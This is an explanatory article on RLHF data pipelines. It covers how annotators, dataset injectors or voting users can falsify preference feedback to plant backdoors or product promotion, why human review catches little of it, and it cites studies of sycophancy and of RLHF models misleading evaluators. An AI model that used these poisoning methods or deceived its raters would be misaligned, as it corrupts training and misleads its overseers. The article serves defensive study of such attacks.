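# Manipulated Feedback in Automated RLHF and the Limits of Human Review

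## How human preferences train a model, and where they can be falsified

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a training program adjusts the model to write more answers of the kind people marked. Developers use this method because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as one of the core intuitions for why preference data works so well.

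Preference training relies on labels that reflect what people think. Someone who deliberately marks the worse answer as better, often enough and on the right topic, may push the model towards behaviour its developer never chose, such as praising a product or stating a falsehood. People check only some of the labels individually, and this human-checked share shrinks when a developer uses another model to supply labels (AI labels). The risk depends on how much false feedback it takes to change a model and how much of that feedback reviewers can catch.

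### From one prompt to a trained model

A language model can at first only continue text. Developers train it on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning, so that it answers questions in a usable form. They then train it using human preferences.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Where should I put my savings?" and writes two answers. Answer A explains how to compare interest rates and fees. Answer B recommends a bank called Northgate. An annotator, a person paid to compare or rate a model's answers, marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's label make one preference pair.

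Both answers normally come from the model in training or a closely related one. Models differ in how they write, and Lambert reports that preferences over a closely related model's text make training more robust. The annotator may also record how strongly she prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but training usually uses only which answer she preferred. Because the label only compares the two answers, the pair can be useful even if both are wrong, and a reviewer who finds a poor answer marked as the winner can't conclude from that alone that the label is bad.

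The developer then trains a reward model on many such pairs. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. The link between scores and labels is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) - r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

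Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded winner. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 if someone has reversed the label. The reversed label also produces a larger push on the gap between the scores, proportional to 0.73 rather than 0.27 for the true label. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore pushes them almost three times as hard as one that agrees, regardless of who gave it or why, because the formula has no term for either.

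The next step trains the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the language model. The policy writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the goal as the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the policy and the model it started from. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into text unlike anything in the preference pairs, where the scores are unreliable.

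That goal has an exact solution, an ideal policy in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The gap of 1 between A and B multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(2), about 7, when β is 0.5, and by exp(10), about 22,000, when β is 0.1. Real training stops well short of this ideal but moves toward it, so a modest difference in scores can make the model almost certain to write one answer rather than the other.

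Developers can also use the scores for best-of-N sampling, as *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did. The policy writes N answers to each prompt (32 in the paper's experiments), the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the top-scoring answer to each prompt before the next round. With either method, the reward model replaces the annotators at this stage and scores answers that none of them has read. A false pattern in the scores can therefore affect training on every prompt where it occurs. A manipulator also loses some control, because he can neither write nor label the new answers.

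### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. The trick is to run the exact solution backwards. If the scores determine the ideal policy, then the policy determines the gaps between the scores:

r(A) - r(B) = β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) - log(p(B)/p₀(B))]

Here p is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the separate scores, and the rescaling factor cancels because it is the same for both answers. Training becomes a classification problem in which the goal is to raise the probability of the recorded winner relative to the loser.

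Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The bracket is then log 4, about 1.39, the implied gap is 0.14, and the predicted preference for A is only 53 percent, so training continues to raise A relative to B. Rafailov and colleagues show that the updates are largest on pairs that the policy currently ranks opposite to the label. This again gives weight to labels that contradict the rest.

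DPO uses no separate reward model, so a tester cannot check one for manipulation before it shapes the policy. The tester can still compute the implied scores from the finished policy and the starting model.

### Who supplies the feedback

Human feedback reaches developers from paid annotators, from public datasets and from users' votes, and a manipulator has different powers in each.

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, according to Lambert. A developer typically signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions and receives the answer pairs in weekly batches. A small contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks. The simplest way for an annotator to cheat is a label flip, which reverses which answer in an existing pair is marked as better. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang,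 Xu and Lai, 2026) defines the attack as swapping the winner and loser in at most K of N pairs, while leaving every prompt and answer unchanged. The poison rate is the fraction of training pairs that someone has manipulated, so 50 flips among 10,000 pairs make a rate of 0.5 percent.

Some annotators also write the prompts. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagine an annotator who ends harmful requests with a secret word, "SUDO", and then marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator aims to create a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase or topic is present. The model would behave well on ordinary prompts, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. The annotator can only choose between two answers, not write them, and Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts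 when training the policy.

One partial remedy is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Rando and Tramèr mention this in a footnote, and note that a single annotator did both in the public Anthropic dataset they used. The same split has also been suggested for a reason unrelated to manipulation, which is that people may favour answers that flatter the views in their own prompts. Lambert points out that the split is hardly practical for conversations of several turns, which have to go on in real time, because the person writing the prompts would have to wait for someone else's ranking.

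Preference pairs are expensive to collect, so many developers download public ones. A manipulator can add pairs he has written himself, called injected pairs, to these public datasets, and he controls the prompt, both answers and the label in each. Baumgärtner and colleagues built three kinds of injected pairs to promote or disparage a chosen name. In the savings example, the first kind would prefer praise for Northgate to an answer that people had originally rejected, the second would prefer praise for Northgate to criticism of it, and the third would prefer the originally rejected answer to the criticism. They had a language model rewrite the dataset's own preferred answers to include the name, which kept the injected text similar to the rest of the dataset. The manipulator has no control over how developers use the data.

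The sources also overlap. One of the two datasets in that study took its preferences from Reddit users' upvotes and downvotes, so a developer who downloads a dataset may be getting preferences that came from user votes.

Chat services also collect votes from their users, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, sometimes as a choice between two. Some companies use the votes only to compare models. Others train on them, either with methods that don't need paired answers, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), or by turning the votes into one of several reward signals.

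An ordinary user chooses the prompt and votes on the answers but cannot write them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way round this. The user asks the model to flip a coin and give one statement on heads (say, "Northgate is the safest bank") and another on tails ("No single bank is the safest"), then votes for the wanted statement whenever it appears. The coin flip matters because the user cannot vote for a statement the model never writes, and the vote teaches the model nothing if it always writes that statement. The user can also add an ordinary question about savings to the prompt, hoping that the preference will carry over to people who ask the question without the coin flip.

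### What counts as manipulation

Manipulated feedback means labels or votes that someone gives to change the model's behaviour rather than to report a judgement. It is coordinated manipulation when it comes from several accounts, or as many labels from one account, and aims at a single change. Wanting to influence the model is not enough to make feedback manipulated, since many people who click thumbs-down hope that the next version will do better. A workable test is whether the person would have asked the same questions and marked the same answers if the marks had no effect on any model.

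Honest disagreement among raters is legitimate feedback. Some people would rather have the name of a bank than an explanation of interest rates, and a 73 percent preference for response A means that 27 percent chose response B in good faith. Their labels are data about what people like, and a screening rule that deleted every minority label would delete them too.

Careless labelling also passes, though it damages the data. Yang and colleagues distinguish random noise from strategically chosen flips, and a small calculation illustrates why this matters. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 pairs, 200 of them about savings, and honest annotators prefer the A-type answer in 146 of the 200. If tired annotators reverse 10 percent of all labels at random, they create 1,000 false labels, but about 137 of the savings pairs still favour A. If a manipulator instead reverses 100 of the 146, only 46 favour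 A, so the majority changes sides with a tenth as many false labels. This calculation treats the savings pairs in isolation. A real reward model generalises across topics, so the actual number of flips needed has to come from experiments.

An annotator may also paste the two answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. This probably breaks the contract, but the annotator is trying to save effort rather than influence the model. The developer's records then show a human judgement where there was none, so humans have checked a smaller share of the data than the developer believes. And if many annotators use the same chatbot, they will make similar errors, which could look like coordination.

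A model can also learn to please its raters without anyone manipulating the feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept such behaviour in check, and that users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers. All of these votes could have been sincere. In a related failure called reward hacking, a model learns a shortcut to high scores that has little to do with quality. Baumgärtner and colleagues distinguish this from a poisoning attack, in which someone plants the shortcut on purpose.

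Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose fans of terse, dry writing all vote for terse, dry answers. If they are using the service as they always have, their votes are honest, even if they look alike. If an organiser tells them to vote for terse answers even when those are wrong, that is coordinated manipulation. If the organiser only asks them to turn up and vote as they please, each vote reflects a real preference, but many of the votes exist only because somebody wanted to influence the model. The definition doesn't settle whether this last case is manipulation, and there may be no clear answer. Political campaigns also urge their supporters to vote, and those ballots aren't considered false. Either way, the developer has a skewed sample.

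Public rankings provide a harder case. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the votes decide the models' rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) considers a manipulator who asks questions only in the language in which a favoured model does best against its rivals. The researchers simulated this by adding copies of real visitors' votes in that language. The manipulator never has to mark a worse answer as better, so a reviewer who checked each vote would approve all of them. The votes still fail the test, because he would have had no reason to choose those questions if they didn't affect the ranking. The same selection would also bias any model that a developer trained on the votes.

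Careless labelling can look like manipulation. If an annotator in a hurry marks the longer answer every time, hundreds of labels from one account will favour length, and a reward model trained on them may come to favour it too. Baumgärtner and colleagues recount that an earlier team produced this effect deliberately, by flipping the labels on selected pairs so that the reward model would prefer longer answers. Because the two sets of labels could look much the same, a reviewer who sees such a pattern may have good reason to remove it, but can't call it manipulation without knowing something about the person behind the account.

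### Where someone could look

A review point is a stage at which people or software can look for manipulation. In the order in which a preference pair would reach them, they are:

1. At the admission of contributors, the developer or vendor decides who may label or vote at all, for instance by testing skills, checking identities or blocking bots.
2. At the level of single labels, a second person or a model judges a pair again and compares the verdict with the recorded one.
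3. In each contributor's record, a reviewer looks at all the labels from one account together, including how often they match a gold set (pairs that trusted people have labelled) and how fast they arrive; rate limits and malicious-user detection, which *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) lists among the defences of Chatbot Arena, belong here.
4. In the whole dataset, analysts search for patterns that no single account reveals, such as one bank's name winning nearly every comparison in which it appears.
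5. In the reward model, testers score answers that differ in one respect only, say the name of the bank, and see whether the score moves.
6. In the trained model before release, testers put prompts to it, run standard benchmarks and read what it writes.
7. In behaviour after release, the developer watches the model's answers and users' complaints, and can withdraw the model or return to an earlier version.

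## Published pipelines: how much of the feedback people check

Developers can now collect preference labels much faster than people can read them. If training uses N labels and people have examined h of them, the human-checked share is h/N.

Reviewers' hours limit h, but AI labels are cheap, so N tends to grow. Suppose a team judges 2,500 pairs a week, or 25,000 in ten weeks. If the developer trains on those pairs alone, people have judged 100 percent of the feedback. If a model labels another 225,000 pairs, the share judged by people falls to 10 percent, and at 25 million total pairs it is 0.1 percent. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) assumes such a mix, with more AI labels than human ones. It treats the AI labels as biased whenever a model's probability of preferring an answer differs from people's.

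The share of labels people have looked at includes those they only glanced at as well as those they examined carefully, so it doesn't measure how many false labels they would have noticed.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its 26 million pairs

In July 2025 the developer Skywork AI published a family of eight reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how they gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, and trained on 26 million of them. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99 percent of the 40 million pairs.

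In Stage 1 of the work, people and AI labellers went through roughly 1 million pairs in eight rounds. People produced gold labels and several language models produced "silver" labels. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it against the gold ones. Stage 2 covered the remaining pairs and used no human annotation.

If people had checked every Stage 1 pair, they would have checked 1 million of the 26 million pairs, or 3.8 percent. Counting labels that people outside the team had given before Skywork downloaded the data does not raise this maximum, because the team put all originally human-labelled pairs into the Stage 1 pool.

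The true figure is lower. In a passage on budgeting, Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2 percent, were fully verified. Their description of the workforce suggests far fewer. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, together made about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. Over 39 weeks, that comes to 78,000 to 117,000 labels, or 0.3 to 0.45 percent of the training pairs. This is consistent with the upper limit of 500,000, but the team would have needed almost 13,000 annotations a week to reach that limit. The paper gives no exact count, but about 100,000 seems the best estimate.

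Annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at a cost of 10 to 70 cents. They saw the conversation and the two answers, along with a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and what to look for in that pair. They could consult search engines and chatbots but had to make the final judgement themselves. To save time, the team also had models mark answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect in advance, so annotators still read the answers but no longer had to ask a chatbot. Some of the 100,000 human labels may therefore be little more than a person's agreement with a model's verdict.

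The team gave annotators the objective, uncontroversial pairs first and threw out pairs that an annotator couldn't decide. This makes sense if the aim is clean data, but human labels are then probably scarcest on subjective questions, where someone promoting a bank or an opinion would want to manipulate the feedback.

### Keeping and flipping pairs without people

In Stage 2, Liu and colleagues used two reward models to accept or reject tens of millions of pairs that nobody would read. The "best" model came from Stage 1 and had learned from silver labels. They trained the "gold" model only on pairs that people had verified.

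The team applied two rules. Under the first, they left a pair unchanged if the best model scored the recorded winner higher than the loser, by any margin. If the loser scored higher, AI labellers decided. Under the second, they kept a pair only if the gold model agreed with its label and either the best model or the AI labellers did too. About 5 million pairs met the second rule without any new labelling. The team also swapped the winner and loser in some of the 14 million discarded pairs, but used these swapped pairs only to train one experimental model.

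To check the decisions, the team asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. They repeated the test with two of Skywork's older reward models as the filter.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
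| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

This is a large improvement, and most of it comes from the model that learned from human labels. People still disputed 14 percent of the kept labels. If that rate held for all 26 million pairs, people would dispute about 3.6 million labels. Many of those disputes would be honest disagreements, though. When people relabelled the gold pairs without AI tools, they matched the original gold label on only 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective pairs.

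The agreement rates are weak evidence about manipulation. If someone had planted 26,000 false pairs, those pairs would make up 0.1 percent of the training data, and removing them all would raise the 86 percent agreement rate by about a tenth of a point at most. Liu and colleagues don't state how many pairs people judged in the test, but a change that small would be undetectable in any plausible sample.

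The filter should catch many label flips in which a clearly worse answer wins, but it is unlikely to reject an injected pair in which a fluent answer praising Northgate, the bank from the earlier example, beats a genuinely poor one. Baumgärtner and colleagues built injected pairs of this kind, and a reward model that scored only quality would be right to approve them.

### How one human label gains influence

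By the estimate above, there were about 260 training labels for every human label, or 26 million in total. The human labels affected many of the others.

One route ran through the choice of what to label next. In each round, a program went through the gold pairs and fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool for the AI labellers. The number it fetched, k, depended on p, the probability that the current reward model gave to the recorded winner:

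k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 - p), rounded up

If the model gives a true label a probability of 95 percent, the program fetches one similar pair. If an annotator has reversed that label, the probability is 5 percent and the program fetches eight. The rule is meant to direct effort to topics where the model makes mistakes, but a false label looks exactly like a mistake by the model, so its topic receives the most new labels.

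Gold pairs also served as worked examples. Before an AI labeller judged a pair, the program added up to eight similar gold pairs to the labeller's instructions, with the human verdicts and the notes. When Liu and colleagues had the labellers judge gold pairs again, adding these examples raised agreement with the human labels from 87 to 93 percent on objective pairs and from 77 to 84 percent on subjective ones. This suggests that AI labellers would also follow human labels that are wrong, though the team reports no test of that.

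The human labels improved the reward models considerably. On an early version of the data, the models reached an average benchmark score of 83 after eight rounds with human guidance, including corrected labels. Models trained by the same procedure with AI labels alone reached 74.5.

*RLTHF* (2025) reports similarly large gains from a small share of human labels on two public datasets. GPT-4o labelled the pairs first, and people then labelled a targeted 6 to 7 percent of them. Reward model accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent on HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot conversations where people labelled 6 percent of the pairs, and from 78.8 to 88.0 percent on TL;DR, a set of summaries.

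What could one false gold label do? No experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* answers this, so the following is inference from the published design.

Suppose an annotator marks the answer recommending Northgate as better in one gold pair about savings. Annotators also edit the notes attached to gold pairs, so he adds that good financial advice names a specific bank. The reward model disagrees with his label, and the program fetches eight similar savings pairs. When the AI labellers judge each of the eight, their examples probably include his pair and note. This may change some of their verdicts, which help train the next version of the reward model. If that version still disagrees with him, the program can fetch eight more pairs in the next round, for up to 64 over eight rounds.

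In Stage 2, the false label can affect the data through both the gold model, which learned from it directly, and the best model, which learned from AI labels that the false label may have altered. Both models score the savings pairs among the tens of millions that remain. A pair favouring Northgate stays in the data if both models favour Northgate even slightly, and no person reads it.

A single false label would most likely affect a handful of similar pairs and go no further. The annotator's pair is one of up to eight examples, and the others may be labeled honestly. Several AI models answer repeatedly before the program combines their verdicts. One label among 100,000 should barely change the gold model.

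Several false labels on the same narrow topic could have a much larger effect, because the AI labellers' instructions include only the nearest gold pairs. Suppose the gold set contains 40 pairs about savings and the annotator has falsified 25 of them. If the program draws evenly on the 40, five of the eight examples in a typical set of instructions are false. Those 25 labels are 0.025 percent of 100,000 and, at the team's reported pace, roughly one annotator's output for a day. An audit that samples the gold set at random could easily miss them, so it would make sense to check the gold labels topic by topic.

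### What other developers report

Skywork still employed annotators, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference data that nobody labelled. To train the "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, the team had a large model and a much smaller one each answer 200,000 prompts. The larger model is better overall, so its answer was always labelled the winner. On this description, h is zero, though the developers did check the results in other ways, such as asking the trained models informal test questions.

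The same models then went through reinforcement learning on 104,869 prompts. Software rules or tests scored answers to about 80 percent of them:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | Comparison with a reference answer |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | Rules that check each stated constraint |
| Programming | 23,110 | Test cases that run the code |
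| General chat | 21,387 | A language model acting as judge |

Automatic checks can themselves depend on AI. For 12,070 of the programming problems, models rewrote the problem and wrote both the solution and the test cases. The team kept a problem only if the solution passed more than 80 percent of the tests, and deleted the tests the solution failed. This removes tests that conflict with the solution, but it would miss an error that the solution and the tests share.

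NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists 82,000 preference pairs for its reward model, including 10,000 from HelpSteer2, a human-annotated dataset, and 40,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. The developers generated further pairs by having a strong model write bad answers and a weaker one write good ones. If people scored all of HelpSteer3, as they did HelpSteer2, the human-checked share is about 61 percent. Some pipelines therefore still have a large human-checked share, at least where N is in the tens of thousands.

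*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) keeps RLHF as a separate stage from reinforcement learning on several kinds of tasks. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the released collection of tasks has 93,244 items in seven groups. It trained on six of those groups with automatic checkers, which scored accepted answers 1 and all others 0. A single figure for the share of feedback that people checked would be misleading for such a model, because preference labels and maths checkers affect different parts of its behaviour.

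The most recent of these reports, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes RLHF with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement. The reward model compares each new answer with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4. The training blend includes "newly collected preference data", but the account of this stage doesn't state how many pairs that is or who labelled them, so an outsider can't calculate h/N. Liu and colleagues give unusual detail on their annotators' pace and pay, but readers still have to estimate the number of human labels.

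All of these developers publish data or model weights. Their reports can't establish what the share is at companies that release neither.

### Fewer human labels to falsify

A low human-checked share can also protect a pipeline, because it can leave a dishonest annotator fewer labels to falsify. The Olmo 3 Think data has no labels that such an annotator could flip, while the Nemotron-Cascade data may have had tens of thousands. Nemotron-Cascade therefore looks far safer when only h/N is compared, even though Olmo 3 Think looks safer by the number of labels an annotator could falsify.

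Rewards that a program can check strengthen the argument. A program that compares a maths answer with a reference, runs code against tests or verifies a formal proof gives the same result regardless of who submitted the question. Someone can corrupt that result only by changing the reference, the tests or the program. A developer can restrict who changes these, and can also rerun the checks later, which isn't possible in the same way with an annotator's judgement. Liu and colleagues also found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on maths and coding problems, which many people lack the expertise to judge.

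However, each remaining part affects more of the feedback. Changing one sentence in the instructions to Olmo 3's judge could alter the rewards on all 21,387 chat prompts. An annotator labelling 25 pairs a day would need more than three working years to label that many. This concentration favours the developer only if someone actually guards and rereads those instructions.

Removing human labels doesn't remove bias either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined another Olmo 3 preference mixture, which contained 125,000 pairs labelled by the strong-model, weak-model rule, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 longer conversations. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after training on this mixture. Training on only the rule-labelled pairs, whose labels no annotator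 could have flipped, produced a higher rate than training on only the GPT-judged pairs.

The case for automation is also weakest on the topics that someone trying to manipulate opinion would choose. No program can verify that Northgate is the right bank for a particular person. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an AI judge scores a fifth of the prompts, and a question like that would be among them. Skywork's own comparison suggests that AI judgement alone did little to improve its preference data. In the first round of Stage 1, curation by language models raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

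## Rater studies: what a reviewer can tell from one comparison

One way to check a preference label is to have a second person compare the same two answers. A reviewer can spot a mistake when the task has a known answer, as when someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog". But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data usually has no such "true label", because annotators may legitimately prefer different answers. A reviewer who disagrees with a label therefore can't tell from the pair alone whether the annotator was careless or dishonest, or just had a different opinion.

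### How often honest raters disagree

People often disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and showed them pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by ten points either way, and some participants may have moved to "about the same" rather than switched to the other answer. Still, the answers in each pair differed substantially, because the study had selected them that way.

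Agreement between people varies by dataset. Annotators for *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data, agreed with each other on nearly 80 percent of 300 samples, which the paper compares with 60 to 75 percent elsewhere. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 Prolific participants judge pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They matched the published labels 56 percent of the time, while Anthropic's researchers had matched the company's annotators about 63 percent of the time. Someone rechecking that dataset would dispute roughly two labels in five, even if nobody had manipulated them.

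A larger panel doesn't produce a consensus either. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the data. They had more than two labels to choose from, which makes unanimity harder, but it would be rare with two as well. In the savings pair from the first section, 73 percent of people prefer answer A, so two independent annotators would agree 61 percent of the time, and five would be unanimous only 21 percent of the time.

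### What one disagreement is worth

Suppose 1 label in 200 comes from a manipulator who always marks B, and 73 percent of honest people prefer A. An honest reviewer will disagree with 39 percent of the honest labels and 73 percent of the manipulator's, so her disagreement raises the chance that a label is manipulated only from 0.5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

A disagreement is stronger evidence on a clear-cut pair, where 95 percent of people prefer A. The reviewer disagrees with 9.5 percent of honest labels and 95 percent of the manipulator's. One disagreement therefore raises the chance that the annotator is the manipulator to only about 5 percent, so an accusation based on it would usually be wrong.

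Adding reviewers gives only limited help in detecting manipulation. A thousand of them could establish that 73 percent of people prefer A, but 27 percent of honest annotators would still have marked B. A label for B is therefore at most 1/0.27, or 3.7, times as likely to come from the manipulator as from an honest annotator. That puts the chance of manipulation at 1.8 percent, and a larger panel can't raise it. Because a panel measures only how popular an answer is, a reviewer would need other evidence, such as the rest of the annotator's labels, to find out why that annotator chose B.

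### Labels with no preference behind them

Some honest labels don't express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative, and they call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference data contains many of them. They propose four consistency tests for finding them:

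- A temporal test has the same person rate the same item again later.
- A framing test rewords the item without changing its meaning.
- An order test changes the order in which the rater sees the items.
- A cross-item test compares a person's ratings of several items that concern the same value.

The researchers ran the temporal test on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where the same person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. For example, one person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences, meaning opinions that people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Four suggested that the rater had misunderstood the task, and one looked like a real but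 unsettled opinion. These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, and the classification depends on the researchers' own reading.

It's unclear how common such inconsistency is in PRISM. The main text reports it in 20 percent of 683 pairs of near-identical items, but an appendix reports it in 55 percent of about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

The framing test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. For prompts treated as equivalent, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, this result is based on three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

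Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the majority judgement. For each annotator, they measured how widely her ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random samples of her own ratings. A ratio near 1 means her ratings varied about as much within the theme as in the random samples. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than those above the median. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of harm on 18.6 percent of prompts.

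The support for the 18.6 percent figure is hard to follow. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. These counts don't correspond to 18.6 percent in any obvious way. They also show that removing either half changes some verdicts, as one would expect with small panels and close calls. According to the paper's abstract, filtering also moves the average rating by 13 points, but that is the gap between the halves. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half as much.

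The ratio may also penalise careful annotators, because one who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme will have more varied ratings than one who rates them all 80. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on this measure would improve a reward model.

Consistency tests are poorly suited to catching manipulators, because a manipulator who always favours Northgate is consistent. Suppose 5 of 100 annotators work for the bank and a developer drops the less consistent half. If all five remain, their share of the annotators doubles from 5 to 10 percent.

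### Errors that raters share

Collecting more labels averages out honest mistakes only if raters err in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain or distress at work may push many raters the same way, for instance towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They present a hypothesis, a method of auditing for it and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. The pilot would measure the style of answers from three released models and couldn't show that the raters' state had caused any differences it found.

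If a fraction f of labels comes from affected raters, and being affected changes a rater's chance of preferring an answer by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ, however many labels the developer collects. With 20 percent of labels affected and a change of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The inputs to both examples are illustrative.

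The same formula applies to coordinated manipulation, which can also defeat a check based on agreement. If two of the three people labelling a savings pair are told to favour Northgate, the honest one is in the minority, and a developer who removes outliers would remove her label.

### When a wrong answer is persuasive

So far the reviewer has had to judge which answer people prefer. Experiments with real evaluators suggest that judging whether an answer is correct is also difficult under time pressure.

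*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge answers from models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

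| Task, and source of the reward in training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

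The models barely improved at the tasks, but they became more convincing, for instance by inventing plausible quotations or writing faulty programs that passed every test the evaluator tried. The evaluators spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so they weren't getting lazier.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reran part of the training. They found that the reward models in the passage task were never given the passage. The model in training received a shortened version that, by GPT-4o's estimate, lacked the necessary information in 86 to 88 percent of cases. A model trained under those conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer base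 model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

The replication covered only the setting with Chatbot Arena votes, didn't repeat the human study, and changed several things at once. When the replication team restored the missing information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of a realistic design. The replication gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people to the extent first reported.

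The evaluators' mistakes are still informative because real people approved the wrong answers, whatever flaw in the training produced those answers. Even before the model went through RLHF, evaluators misjudged its answers to more than 40 percent of the passage questions, compared with the 50 percent error rate expected from guessing. A manipulator who writes his own answers doesn't need RLHF to make them persuasive. Skywork's annotators had at most five minutes for each pair.

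### Reviewing with help from an AI

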